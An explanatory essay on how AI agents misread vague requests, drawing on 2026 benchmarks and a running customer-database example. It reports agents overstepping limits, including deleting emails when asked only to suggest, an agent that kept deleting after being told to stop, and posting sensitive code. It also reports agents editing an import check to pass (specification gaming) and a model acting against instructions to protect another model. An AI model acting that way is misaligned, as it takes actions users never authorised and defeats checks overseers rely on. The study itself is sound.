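# How AI agents misread vague requests when they turn them into plans

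## From a request to a plan: what an agent does first

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, with little human input between steps. A tool is any operation that the surrounding software carries out for the model, such as a web search, a file edit or a database query. People usually start an agent with a request of a sentence or two. The request seldom specifies everything about the job, so the agent has to decide on one specific task before it can do useful work.

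A reading is one specific task that someone could take a request to mean. The intended task is the one the user wants done, including any conditions they didn't state. An agent misreads a request when it tries to do what the user asked but acts on a reading that differs from the intended task. It can then plan sensibly, use its tools correctly and check its results, and still do the wrong task.

### What the agent has in front of it

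*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the workings of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own computer. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message and control returns to the user. The message may be a report of finished work or a question.

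The user's request comes last in the opening prompt, after a system message, tool definitions, general instructions for the model, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions that the user or project keeps in files (often named AGENTS.md), and the current working directory. On later turns, the prompt also includes the earlier conversation, including tool outputs. When that history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.

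According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the request is only a small part of what the model receives. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also gives the model a system prompt, project files, reusable guides called skills, and memories it saves automatically from earlier work. These can contain conflicting instructions. In transcripts of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found single requests that reached the model with both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" attached. The model generally worked out what the user meant, but it had to resolve the conflict first.

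Most of the material the job concerns is not in the opening prompt, so the agent has to open files and run queries to see it. Agents tend to do this first. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collects almost 18,000 logged coding sessions from open-source developers, found that agents typically read and search before they change anything.

### From the message to the plan

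In an invented example, an operations manager at a retailer tells an agent with access to the company's customer database, "Clean up the old customer records before Friday's migration."

An agent asked to clean up old customer records has to settle the goal, since "clean up" can mean delete the records, archive them, or correct them. It has to fill in the parameters. "Old" has no set date, so the agent could count from the day a customer signed up, their last order, or their last login. It also has to choose what will count as done, perhaps a table with no long-inactive customers or one that the new system imports without errors. Then it writes a task list and acts. Commitment is the point at which the agent stops deciding what the task is and starts carrying it out.

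Say the database holds 40,000 customers. One agent decides the manager wants customers deleted. It backs up the table, selects the 12,000 customers who have ordered nothing for three years, deletes them along with their order history, checks that no remaining record refers to a deleted customer, and reports the count. The new system receives the remaining 28,000 customers on Friday.

A second agent decides that the manager wants the records corrected. It also makes a backup, then picks out the records that predate the company's current sign-up form. It merges 900 duplicates, converts phone numbers and postcodes to the new system's format, and runs a successful trial import. On Friday the new system receives 39,100 customers. A reviewer who checked only how well each agent carried out its plan would approve both jobs.

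A model need not make these decisions one at a time, in the order listed. Its first output may be a database query that filters on the date of the last order, which assumes a definition of "old" that is never stated. Many models write out some reasoning before they act, but the user may see little of it. In the Codex exchange that Bolin printed, the reasoning comes back as a short summary and an encrypted block.

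The agent does not always write a task list, either. In Codex, the model records a plan by calling a tool, just as it would to run a command. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide for developers, recommends a prompt that tells the model to skip that tool for roughly the easiest 25% of tasks and not to message the user mid-turn about its plans. The model could easily treat a nine-word request about customer records as an easy task. Some products offer a planning mode, in which the agent may read files and ask questions but may not change anything until the user approves a plan. The plan shows the user how the agent interpreted the request, provided it names the cutoff date and the user reads it.

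How soon an agent commits depends partly on instructions like these. The same prompt instructs the model to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions and ask for clarification only when "truly blocked". OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, describes a model that may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For developers who want the model to keep going, the guide suggests letting it make reversible assumptions if it states them, but having it stop before destructive or irreversible actions. Under that rule, the first agent should have stopped before deleting 12,000 customers, unless it reasoned that the backup made the deletion reversible.

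### Why people leave so much unsaid

The manager's sentence is ordinary speech and would probably have worked between two colleagues. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker "implicates", or conveys without saying. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the answer would be irrelevant if it were shut, so the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it is open, or at least may be.

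The driver can make that inference because he assumes the passer-by is cooperating. Grice called this the cooperative principle, the assumption that people contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Under two of his maxims, those of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, though he had some doubts about the second. A manager who explained to a long-standing colleague what "clean up" meant would be telling the colleague things they both knew.

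Grice also listed what a hearer uses to work out an implied meaning:

- the conventional meaning of the words, and what they refer to
- the cooperative principle and its maxims
- the context of the remark
- background knowledge
- the fact, or the shared assumption, that all of this is available to both people

A colleague may remember that the last migration failed on badly formatted postcodes, and the manager may be counting on that memory. An agent has the words and, from its training, a good general grasp of how people talk. It has only the context and background that the harness loaded or that it can find with its tools. Mutual knowledge is the weakest element, since the manager may have no clear idea which of these things the agent has seen. Even a well-informed hearer can be unable to tell exactly what a speaker implied, because, as Grice allowed, several explanations may fit a remark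 equally well, and the implication is then indefinite.

People deal with much of this by talking. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share "common ground", and the work of adding to it "grounding". In a recorded conversation they analysed, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. In their view, Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara shows that she has understood it. The two need to understand each other only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People can show understanding with a nod, an "uh huh", steady attention, or a next remark that fits.

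This helps explain why requests are short. Clark and Brennan argued that people try to minimise their combined effort, and that offering a rough version and letting the listener help often takes less effort than composing a perfect one alone. The manager's nine words are a reasonable opening if the manager can expect the listener to ask, "the lapsed accounts, you mean?"

An agent often starts work without showing how it understood the request. Its tool calls may scroll past unread, so the user's main evidence is the work it hands over. The wait for that work is often short. In Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found a median turn of about 20 seconds, although one turn in a thousand ran for 55 minutes or longer. But a short turn offers little protection if the agent deletes something. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, but that figure is hard to judge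 on its own because many turns don't call for a question.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users to think of its model Claude as "a brilliant but new employee" who lacks context on their norms and workflows, and to try a prompt out on a colleague who knows little about the task. The comparison slightly overstates how much context an agent picks up, because a new employee overhears conversations, notices which deletions worry colleagues, and learns by the second week which tables the finance team depends on. Project files and saved memories replace some of this, if someone wrote down the relevant fact or the agent saved it. When they don't cover something, the model acts on its best guess of what the user wants, according to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), and longer jobs involve more such guesses.

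### Why benchmarks hid the problem

Standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, long revealed little about how agents interpret vague requests, because they give the agent a goal, the constraints and the criteria for success. A test of whether a model can write correct code has to define "correct", or the score will partly reflect how well the model guesses. But *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers at work rarely supply a complete specification upfront. The tests also reward more autonomy than users may want. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex guide recommends more autonomy, or a non-interactive mode, for evaluations, and adds that more clarification may be desirable in actual use.

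When a benchmark of vague requests scores only the finished product, a bad result could come from misreading the request or from poor work. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by testing how well an agent identified the user's task without having it carry the task out. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden parts are the user's task and how much of it the user has so far worked out or revealed.) The researchers took fully specified tasks from three existing benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one as a vaguer opening request. A simulated user, played by a language model that knew the full task, then answered the agent's questions for up to 15 turns before the agent committed. After each turn, the researchers asked the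 agent in a separate thread to rank 15 candidate tasks, including the real one.

With the vaguest opening requests, 14 models put the right task first an average of 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line tasks. Random guessing would give about 7%. The comparison is clearest in shopping, where all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the ordinary, fully specified version but between 8% and 54% on the vague version. Skill at the task therefore did not account for the spread.

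The averages are low partly because the test is hard. In one case, the opening request was "I need something to keep him busy", the right product was a particular toy excavator, and the wrong candidates were similar items from the same search results. The researchers also ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and the models date from early 2026. In an easier version of the test with more concrete opening requests, 50 people, each asking about one of five products, found the right one 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the conversations contained more information than the models extracted.

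These results depend heavily on the simulated user. When Dai and colleagues replaced it with real people, three models identified the right task 41% of the time, compared with 42% with the simulated user. But these people had already decided what they wanted, so the check does not cover users who are still unsure. Real users also change their minds, contradict themselves and lose patience, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulator does not capture the full range of this behavior. Two newer benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, base their simulated users on the coding sessions in SWE-chat.

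## How a request can leave the task open

The operations manager's request, "Clean up the old customer records before Friday's migration," can fall short in several ways that call for different responses. If "clean up" could mean either delete or correct, the manager can clarify it with one word. If the company has moved the migration to Thursday, the request is wrong however the agent interprets it, and the agent has to tell the manager. Researchers use overlapping names for these problems, but six kinds are worth distinguishing.

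### Six kinds of shortfall

| Kind | Definition | In the customer-records job |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The request has two or more complete readings | "Clean up" can mean delete, archive or correct |
| Underspecification | The request and its context together lack information needed to fix the task | Nothing the agent has, or can find, gives a cutoff for "old" |
| False presupposition | The user takes for granted something untrue | The migration is now on Thursday |
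| Contradiction | No result could satisfy every part of the request | The manager adds that no record may change, move or disappear |
| Infeasibility | The request is consistent, but the agent lacks the means to carry it out | The agent can read the database but not write to it |
| Unformed goal | The user has not yet decided what they want | The manager knows the table is a mess and has thought no further |

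A clearly worded request can contain a false presupposition. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, presupposing that there is only one, when the records hold two in that name. A listener normally accepts a presupposition, in the philosopher David Lewis's phrase, "provided that nobody objects", and Zhao and colleagues argue that for an agent a tool result can be the objection. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that plan for robots, uses the narrower term "false premise" only for cases like "Turn off the monitor" when the monitor is already off. It classifies a request for a rubber duck that isn't in the room as a missing referent instead.

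Contradictory and infeasible requests both rule out success, but an agent can spot a contradiction from the wording alone, while infeasibility may depend on the condition of the computer. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) asked agents to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which gives every user full access. Anyone who knows what 777 means can see the conflict in the request. They also asked for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space used as overflow memory), which was impossible only because the disk was too small. Across 30 contradictory or infeasible tasks, the nine models they tested pursued the goal anyway in 87% of cases on average. Some attempts to create the partition left the virtual machine unable to boot.

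A request can also contradict the material that comes with it. *SpecGuard* (2026) deals with coding tasks whose description conflicts with the tests that the finished code must pass. The method uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to certify before the agent starts that no code could satisfy both. It certified the conflict in up to 51% of the benchmark tasks that had one.

Whether a request is feasible depends on the tools the agent has. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to make a feasible task infeasible without changing its wording. The researchers ran several agents, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. In the same way, the manager's request becomes infeasible if an administrator revokes the agent's write access.

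An unformed goal differs from the other cases because the missing information doesn't exist yet. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who have a general direction that becomes concrete only when an assistant shows them options. Other users may start with no direction and construct a goal during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) argues that any mechanism for handling a user's intent assumes something about that intent, and that a mismatch between the assumption and the actual intent determines how the mechanism fails. A clarifying question assumes that the user has an answer. A manager who has never thought about a cutoff may make up a number when asked "How many years counts as old?" Showing the manager fifty sample records that would fail the import might help more.

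### The same sentence in two projects

Ambiguity depends only on a request's wording, while underspecification also depends on its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context do not determine a single intended sequence of actions.

Suppose the retailer has a project file that defines old customers as those with no order in 36 months and includes an instruction to move them to an archive table before any migration. The manager's request is then complete. If a second retailer has no such file, the same request leaves the agent to choose both the cutoff and the operation. "Clean up" is ambiguous in both cases, but the request is underspecified only without the file.

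She and colleagues turn the definition into a check on each tool call an agent proposes. The context consists of the request, the tools' documentation, and the history of earlier calls and their results. The tool has to suit a subtask that helps with the request. Each value the agent passes to the tool needs evidence in the context, though the evidence can be indirect. For example, $1,700 follows from two months' rent at $850. Text the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email, is exempt. Finally, no other action may pass the same checks. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it. Declining would also have passed, so the agent had to assume what the user wanted.

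Taken literally, uniqueness is a demanding standard. An agent could archive 12,000 customers in one batch or in twelve, and the manager wouldn't care. The formula sets aside equivalent actions, so whether a request meets the standard depends heavily on what counts as equivalent. It also depends on how the agent describes its subtask. Archiving is an alternative to deletion if the subtask is "deal with inactive customers", but hardly if it is "delete inactive customers", because that wording already specifies deletion.

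Since the context includes earlier tool results, a request can start out underspecified and become complete when the agent opens the right file. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise that an agent look when a read-only call can settle the matter and ask when none can. They also prove that if every permitted lookup returns the same results whether one record fits the description or two, any agent is equally likely to act before its first question in both situations. A more capable agent can't do better, because the lookups don't distinguish the two situations. The second retailer's agent is in a similar position if nobody wrote the cutoff down.

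### What the missing piece is about

*LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows; Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps in requests by content into four categories, based on a study of how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks.

| Missing piece | What the agent lacks | Example from LHAW | In the customer-records job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as done | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? | Delete the records or correct them? |
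| Constraint | Thresholds, limits, methods and other rules | "List top customers." By revenue or by number? | How long without an order makes a customer old? |
| Input | Which data, file, system or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one, and where is it? | The live table or the copy made for the migration? |
| Context | Background such as jargon, business rules or who is who | "Send the report to the team." Which team? | Does a "customer" include trade accounts? |

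"Context" has a narrower meaning in this table than in the definition of underspecification, where it covers all the information available to the agent. Studies also define the labels differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only three categories. It counts missing inputs under context and limits constraints to permissions, access rules and things the agent must preserve. A missing cutoff for "old" is plainly a constraint in LHAW, but not in AM-Bench.

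LHAW also provides a procedure for creating gaps in a complete request. A language model identifies removable pieces of the request and scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would ruin the task) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover the right value). A piece's priority is its criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file that a grader will look for scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent can't guess it. The name of an input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder.

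The procedure can delete a piece or replace it with something vague. Deleting "horizontally centered" from one spreadsheet task left an instruction to "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is odd enough to alert a reader. Pu and colleagues observed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, while a deletion could help them notice that something was missing.

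### What a gap does to repeated runs

The scores are only a model's predictions, so Pu and colleagues then run agents on the altered request several times and classify the gap by how many runs succeed and how many distinct end states they reach. An end state here is the pattern of checkpoints that a run passed and failed, not the full condition of the files or database.

| Class | Successes | Distinct end states | Interpretation |
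|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 0 | Any number | Agents always fail without the missing piece |
| Divergent | At least 1 | 2 or more | Results vary from run to run |
| Benign | At least 1 | 1 | Agents reliably fill the gap |
| New task | 0 | 1 | The altered request is a complete but different task |

Suppose the full request was to move customers with no order in 36 months to the archive table, keep their order history, and confirm that a trial import works. The three checkpoints are the right customers, an intact history and a working import. The altered request says only "old customers", and three agents try it:

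- Run 1 happens to choose 36 months without an order and passes all three checkpoints.
- Run 2 chooses customers who signed up more than five years ago. It fails the first checkpoint and passes the others.
- Run 3 chooses customers who haven't logged in for a year. It also fails the first and passes the others.

The three runs produced one success and two distinct end states, so the gap is divergent. Runs 2 and 3 archived different people, but they share an end state because they passed and failed the same checkpoints. If all three runs had chosen 36 months, all three would have succeeded with the same end state, and the gap would be benign.

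Suppose run 1 had also missed the cutoff. With no successes and one end state, the result would fit the rules for both outcome-critical and new task. LHAW uses a language model to decide such cases. The model judges whether all the runs reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the request as written. Here the three runs used different cutoffs and so reached different answers, which would make the gap outcome-critical. If the altered request had only said to archive the customers, and every run had archived all 40,000, the altered request would count as a new task. LHAW's example is a request to find all users aged 18 to 34, with the age range removed.

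Three runs are a small sample, so a divergent gap can be misclassified. An agent that guesses the right cutoff a third of the time has about a 30% chance of missing it in all three runs (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔), which would make the gap look outcome-critical. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, it has about a 50% chance of succeeding in all three, and the gap would look benign.

### Which gaps matter

The manager also didn't say what to name the backup, whether to work in batches, or what time on Friday to start the migration. Every request omits details like these, and an agent that asked about all of them would be a nuisance. A linguistic test would pick out the gaps where a careful reader can see two meanings or missing information, while an outcome test such as LHAW's picks out those where runs fail or end differently.

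The two tests can disagree in either direction. In a sample entry from Pu and colleagues, the original task was to write a job description for a newly graduated software engineer. The altered version left out the kind of job, so the obvious question was "What type of job description should I create?" Yet every run passed every checkpoint, so the gap counts as benign.

AM-Bench contains the opposite case, in which a request leaves something out but still reads as complete. Huang and colleagues wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks, plus six versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. When a request omitted its restrictions, such as a ban on opening protected material in a scheduling task, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about the same as with the full version (77.0%).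 But none of these runs counted as a success, because every agent that finished had broken a restriction it hadn't been told about. It is debatable whether those agents misread anything. They did the wrong task if the intended task includes conditions the user left unsaid, but no reader could have known those conditions from the request alone.

The result of an outcome test also depends on which agent is tested. Pu and colleagues labelled 31 altered coding tasks outcome-critical, which should mean that agents can't succeed without the missing piece. GPT-5.2 solved none of them in three attempts each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%, so many of the missing pieces were not critical for Claude.

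Whether an agent acts on an ambiguous request also depends on what its search tool returns. In tasks like the Sophia Silva request, 36 older agents acted in 80% of runs on average when only one record matched. When two records matched, Zhao and colleagues found that the agents still acted in 79% of runs if the search returned only the first record. They acted in 54% if it returned the first record and a count of two, and in 20% if it listed both records. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted when the search returned a count or a full list, but nearly always did when it gave no sign of a second record.

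A gap in a request matters in practice when a reasonable way of filling it would produce a result the user would reject. A linguistic test finds too many gaps and misses unstated restrictions. An outcome test requires a written description of the intended task, and its results depend on which agents are tested. It also ignores severity, counting a header in the wrong shade of blue and the deletion of 12,000 customer records as one failure each.

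### Which faults do most damage

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Bench*, compared several kinds of faulty request on the same tasks. They drew partly on Grice's maxims of conversation and distinguished four faults:

- **Intention.** The user's goal is hard to recover. In one case, the user muses about technology stocks before asking how many nations won no silver medals.
- **Premise.** The user assumes something false. A question about award-winning films gains a reference to a film festival that never took place.
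- **Parameter.** A needed detail is missing. "How many times did Brazil score during the game on November 6th?" loses its date.
- **Expression.** The wording is unclear. "What are the Notes when the Method is decision?" becomes "What are the Notes when deciding methods?"

Premise faults are false presuppositions, and the parameter example is a case of underspecification. Expression faults include ambiguity, but also wording that is merely odd, such as "moon cycle" for "month". The intention category is the least clear-cut, since the question about silver medals is still complete after the remark about stocks.

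The benchmark has 350 tasks. In 200 of them, the agent works in a database or an operating system, which it can inspect directly. In the other 150, it calls outside services through APIs (interfaces that let one program use another) and sees only what they return. The researchers kept a task only if at least two of three older models could solve the original version. They then used language models to insert the faults, and tested seven models on both the original and the faulty requests. They tested the faulty requests with and without allowing the models to ask questions. A simulated user who knew the original request answered the questions in one of five styles, from methodical to evasive.

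To measure damage, Bao and colleagues calculated the fall in the success rate as a share of the original rate. GPT-5.2, for instance, dropped from 91% to 46% on database and operating-system tasks with parameter faults, a relative fall of 49%. These are the averages across the seven models when they could not ask questions:

| Tasks | Intention | Premise | Parameter | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
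| Database and operating system | 44% | 41% | 50% | 46% |
| API | 18% | 34% | 20% | 13% |

Agents' performance fell most in database and operating system tasks when details were missing, and in API tasks when the request contained a false premise. One plausible reason is that an agent with a database can check whether, say, a festival named in the request exists, while an agent calling an outside service often can't. The size of these drops partly reflects how the requests were designed, because the instructions for generating faults called for requests that an agent could solve after clarification "but NOT without clarification".

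Being able to ask helped most with missing details in database and operating-system tasks, where success rose by about 19 percentage points on average. Agents succeeded about 57% of the time with evasive users and 70% with impulsive ones. In API tasks, average success fell when agents could ask. Bao and colleagues call this a "Clarification Paradox", but the effect varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 fell from between 40% and 68% to below 8% on every kind of fault, and Qwen3 also dropped sharply. The other four models changed much less and sometimes improved. In the failures the researchers examined, one agent began producing malformed tool calls once it had the option to ask, and another gave up after an error without asking anything. The large drops probably reflect how those models handled the test's format more than the value of asking.

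The researchers also checked whether agents asked for clarification before performing high-risk operations. In database and operating-system tasks with a false premise or a missing detail, they did so only about 29% of the time. In the rest, the agent used a high-risk tool before raising the problem or without raising it at all.

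## Misreading a request, disobeying it and exceeding it

An agent that deletes 12,000 customer records may have misunderstood the manager, broken an instruction, or done something nobody asked for. The database looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A clearer request would have stopped an agent that misunderstood, but not one that understood and went ahead anyway.

### Six failures and how to tell them apart

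| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| Misreading | Was the agent trying to do what the user asked, but on a reading that differs from the intended task? |
| Constraint violation | Did the agent break a condition that the user had stated? |
| Overreach | Did the agent take a kind of action that the user had neither asked for nor authorised? |
| Misdiagnosis | Did the agent act on a false belief about the situation, as opposed to the request? |
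| Specification gaming | Did the agent meet the stated measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose? |
| Knowing disregard | Did the agent act against what it correctly understood the user to want? |

Specification gaming is often called reward hacking when the measure is the score that an agent receives in training. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites an agent that learned to score highly in the racing game CoastRunners by looping in circles, never finishing the race. An agent can do this without knowing what its developers wanted, so specification gaming doesn't imply that it knowingly disregarded their wishes.

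An agent can overreach even when it has access. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, separates technical permission, where the platform won't stop an action, from delegation, where someone assigned the work. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has caused an incident, even if nothing blocked the restart. Similarly, write access to the customer database doesn't show that the manager wanted the agent to change anything in it.

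Knowing disregard includes what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The table's test is broader, because an agent could also knowingly disregard a user's wishes just to save steps.

Suppose the manager wants to move customers with no order in 36 months to an archive table, but has only asked the agent to clean up the old records. Six agents get it wrong in different ways:

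| What the agent did | Misreading | Constraint violation | Overreach | Misdiagnosis | Gaming | Knowing disregard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took "clean up" to mean delete, and deleted the 12,000 inactive customers | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Archived the right customers but deleted 900 duplicates, although the manager had added "delete nothing" | Depends | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends |
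| Archived the right customers, then merged some duplicate suppliers as a bonus | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Applied the 36-month cutoff to a date field that left out shop purchases, and so archived 3,000 active customers | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Edited the import check to skip old records, because the manager had said to stop once the check showed no errors | Depends | No | Yes | No | Yes | Depends |
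| Noted that the manager wanted an archive, then deleted the customers because it was quicker | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Classifying the entries marked "depends" requires knowing why the agent acted. The agent that deleted duplicates may not have counted merging two records as a deletion, which would be a misreading. It may have understood the ban and ignored it. Or it may have lost the instruction when the harness condensed a long conversation, and so worked from an incomplete request. A reviewer can establish that the agent violated a constraint by comparing the log with the manager's message, but may not be able to tell from the log which of these happened.

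The "disputed" entry depends on what the manager authorised by saying "clean up". If those words gave the agent permission to delete, it misread the manager without exceeding its authority.

### When a question looks like permission

A developer asks a coding agent, "Why does this function read the settings file twice?" The agent removes one of the two reads. The message literally asks for an explanation, but people often phrase requests as questions, and a colleague might take this one as a complaint. The agent misread the developer if it took the message as a request for a fix, and overreached if it took it as a question but made the edit as a favour. The edit is the same in both cases, but the agent's closing message may offer some evidence. "Fixed the duplicate read" would suggest misreading, while an explanation that ends "I also removed the second read" would suggest overreach, though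 neither would be conclusive.

Sometimes the verb in a request leaves less room for doubt about what the agent may do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user named Emily who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily loses nothing important, but the agent still overreached, because "suggest" can hardly mean "delete".

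An agent given a very similar request violated a constraint in February 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw started deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop.

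Even when two reviewers agree on what an agent did, they can disagree on whether it overreached. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also included the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought the extra details went beyond the request, while the language model that judged the run treated them as useful context.

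User approval makes it even harder to tell whether an agent exceeded a request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "ask me before deleting anything". Across that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Yan counts these as overreach because they fell outside the original request, although the users had authorised them in the everyday sense. An approval given during a busy day may be poor evidence of what the person wanted when they assigned the task.

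### What makes a reading wrong

Calling a reading wrong requires a standard. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences revealed by their behaviour, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Interests and values mostly help decide whether an agent should carry out a request it has understood. For example, an agent that refuses a manager's request to delete records because the deletion would harm customers hasn't misread the request. The main candidates for judging an interpretation are the words of the request, what the user had in mind, and what the user would endorse on reflection.

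An agent that deletes the customers has made no mistake if it is judged only by the words of the request, because "clean up" can mean delete. Following the words alone can also produce results that nobody would want. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. Gabriel writes that AI researchers largely agree that they don't want agents to follow instructions in an extremely literal way.

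The same deletion is wrong when judged by what the user had in mind, because the manager was thinking of an archive. This standard fits the way people normally talk about misunderstanding, and the definition of a misreading depends on it. But it is hard to meet, because, as Gabriel points out, an AI system may need a complete model of human language and interaction to grasp the intention behind an instruction, including the culture and institutions that give terms their implied meaning. The manager's past behaviour can help, but it usually fits several explanations. If the manager deleted 500 test accounts before the last migration, the reason could be a preference for small tables or just a dislike of test accounts. Some users also have nothing definite in mind for the agent to match.

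People can also intend something they wouldn't want if they knew more. Suppose the manager does mean deletion, but doesn't know that the accounts team needs the customers' order history for an audit next month. The manager would surely choose an archive if someone mentioned the audit. If the standard is what the user would endorse on reflection, the agent should not delete the records, even though the manager meant it to. Gabriel's version of this standard is what a person would want if they were rational and informed.

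Nobody can observe what the manager would have wanted, so the agent has to correct the preferences it sees. A confident agent could use the same reasoning to override a manager who knows about the audit and has good reasons to delete the records anyway. Gabriel adds that people who are fully informed and reason well may still prefer to harm themselves or others.

What people endorse may also depend on the agent. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people form preferences partly through interaction, so judging a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences they express can't distinguish one that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. A manager who reads a persuasive plan for deleting 12,000 customers may come to endorse it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, which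 makes preferences useful evidence but not the target of alignment. The paper also distinguishes preferring something as a good example of its kind from preferring it all things considered. The manager may think a table of 28,000 active customers is a better table without wanting anyone to delete the other 12,000.

American law takes another approach. It defines an agent as a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The American Law Institute summarizes US law on these relationships in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal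 means by a phrase, that meaning governs. If not, the agent must interpret it as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context, any circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty to the principal.

The casebook illustrates the limits of implied authority with a person whom a principal sends across the country with a package. That person may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. In the customer-records job, making a backup is like buying the petrol, while emailing 12,000 people to say that the company has closed their accounts is more like buying the console.

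The legal standard differs from endorsement on reflection because it doesn't let agents substitute their own view of what would be best. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike fiduciaries who stand in for someone and act in that person's best interests. The agent must interpret instructions in the way the agent reasonably understands the principal would want at the time of acting.

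The four standards give different verdicts on the same deletion:

| Standard | The manager wanted an archive | The manager wanted deletion, unaware of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The words | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| What the user had in mind | Wrong | Right |
| What the user would endorse on reflection | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reasonable interpretation | Depends on what the agent knew and could infer | Acceptable, unless the agent had notice of the audit |

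The legal standard is useful because it separates being wrong from being at fault. Huang and colleagues' agents, which broke restrictions nobody had told them about, were wrong about what the user had in mind but could still have acted reasonably by the legal standard. In the customer deletion case, if a project file says to archive customers before a migration, the agent had notice, and its misreading is much harder to excuse.

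The legal analogy is imperfect because the law assumes that the agent is a person who can owe duties. It is also hard to picture "a reasonable person in the agent's position" when the agent has read far more than any employee but doesn't know what was said in the office last week. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is a capable contractor who has read everything in the agent's context and nothing else. Such a contractor would probably check before deleting 12,000 customer records.

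### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how often agents act beyond what users authorise. They started with 44 real cases from public sources such as news reports, forums and research papers. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and which actions were out of bounds. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but also posts a reply containing sensitive code under the user's name.

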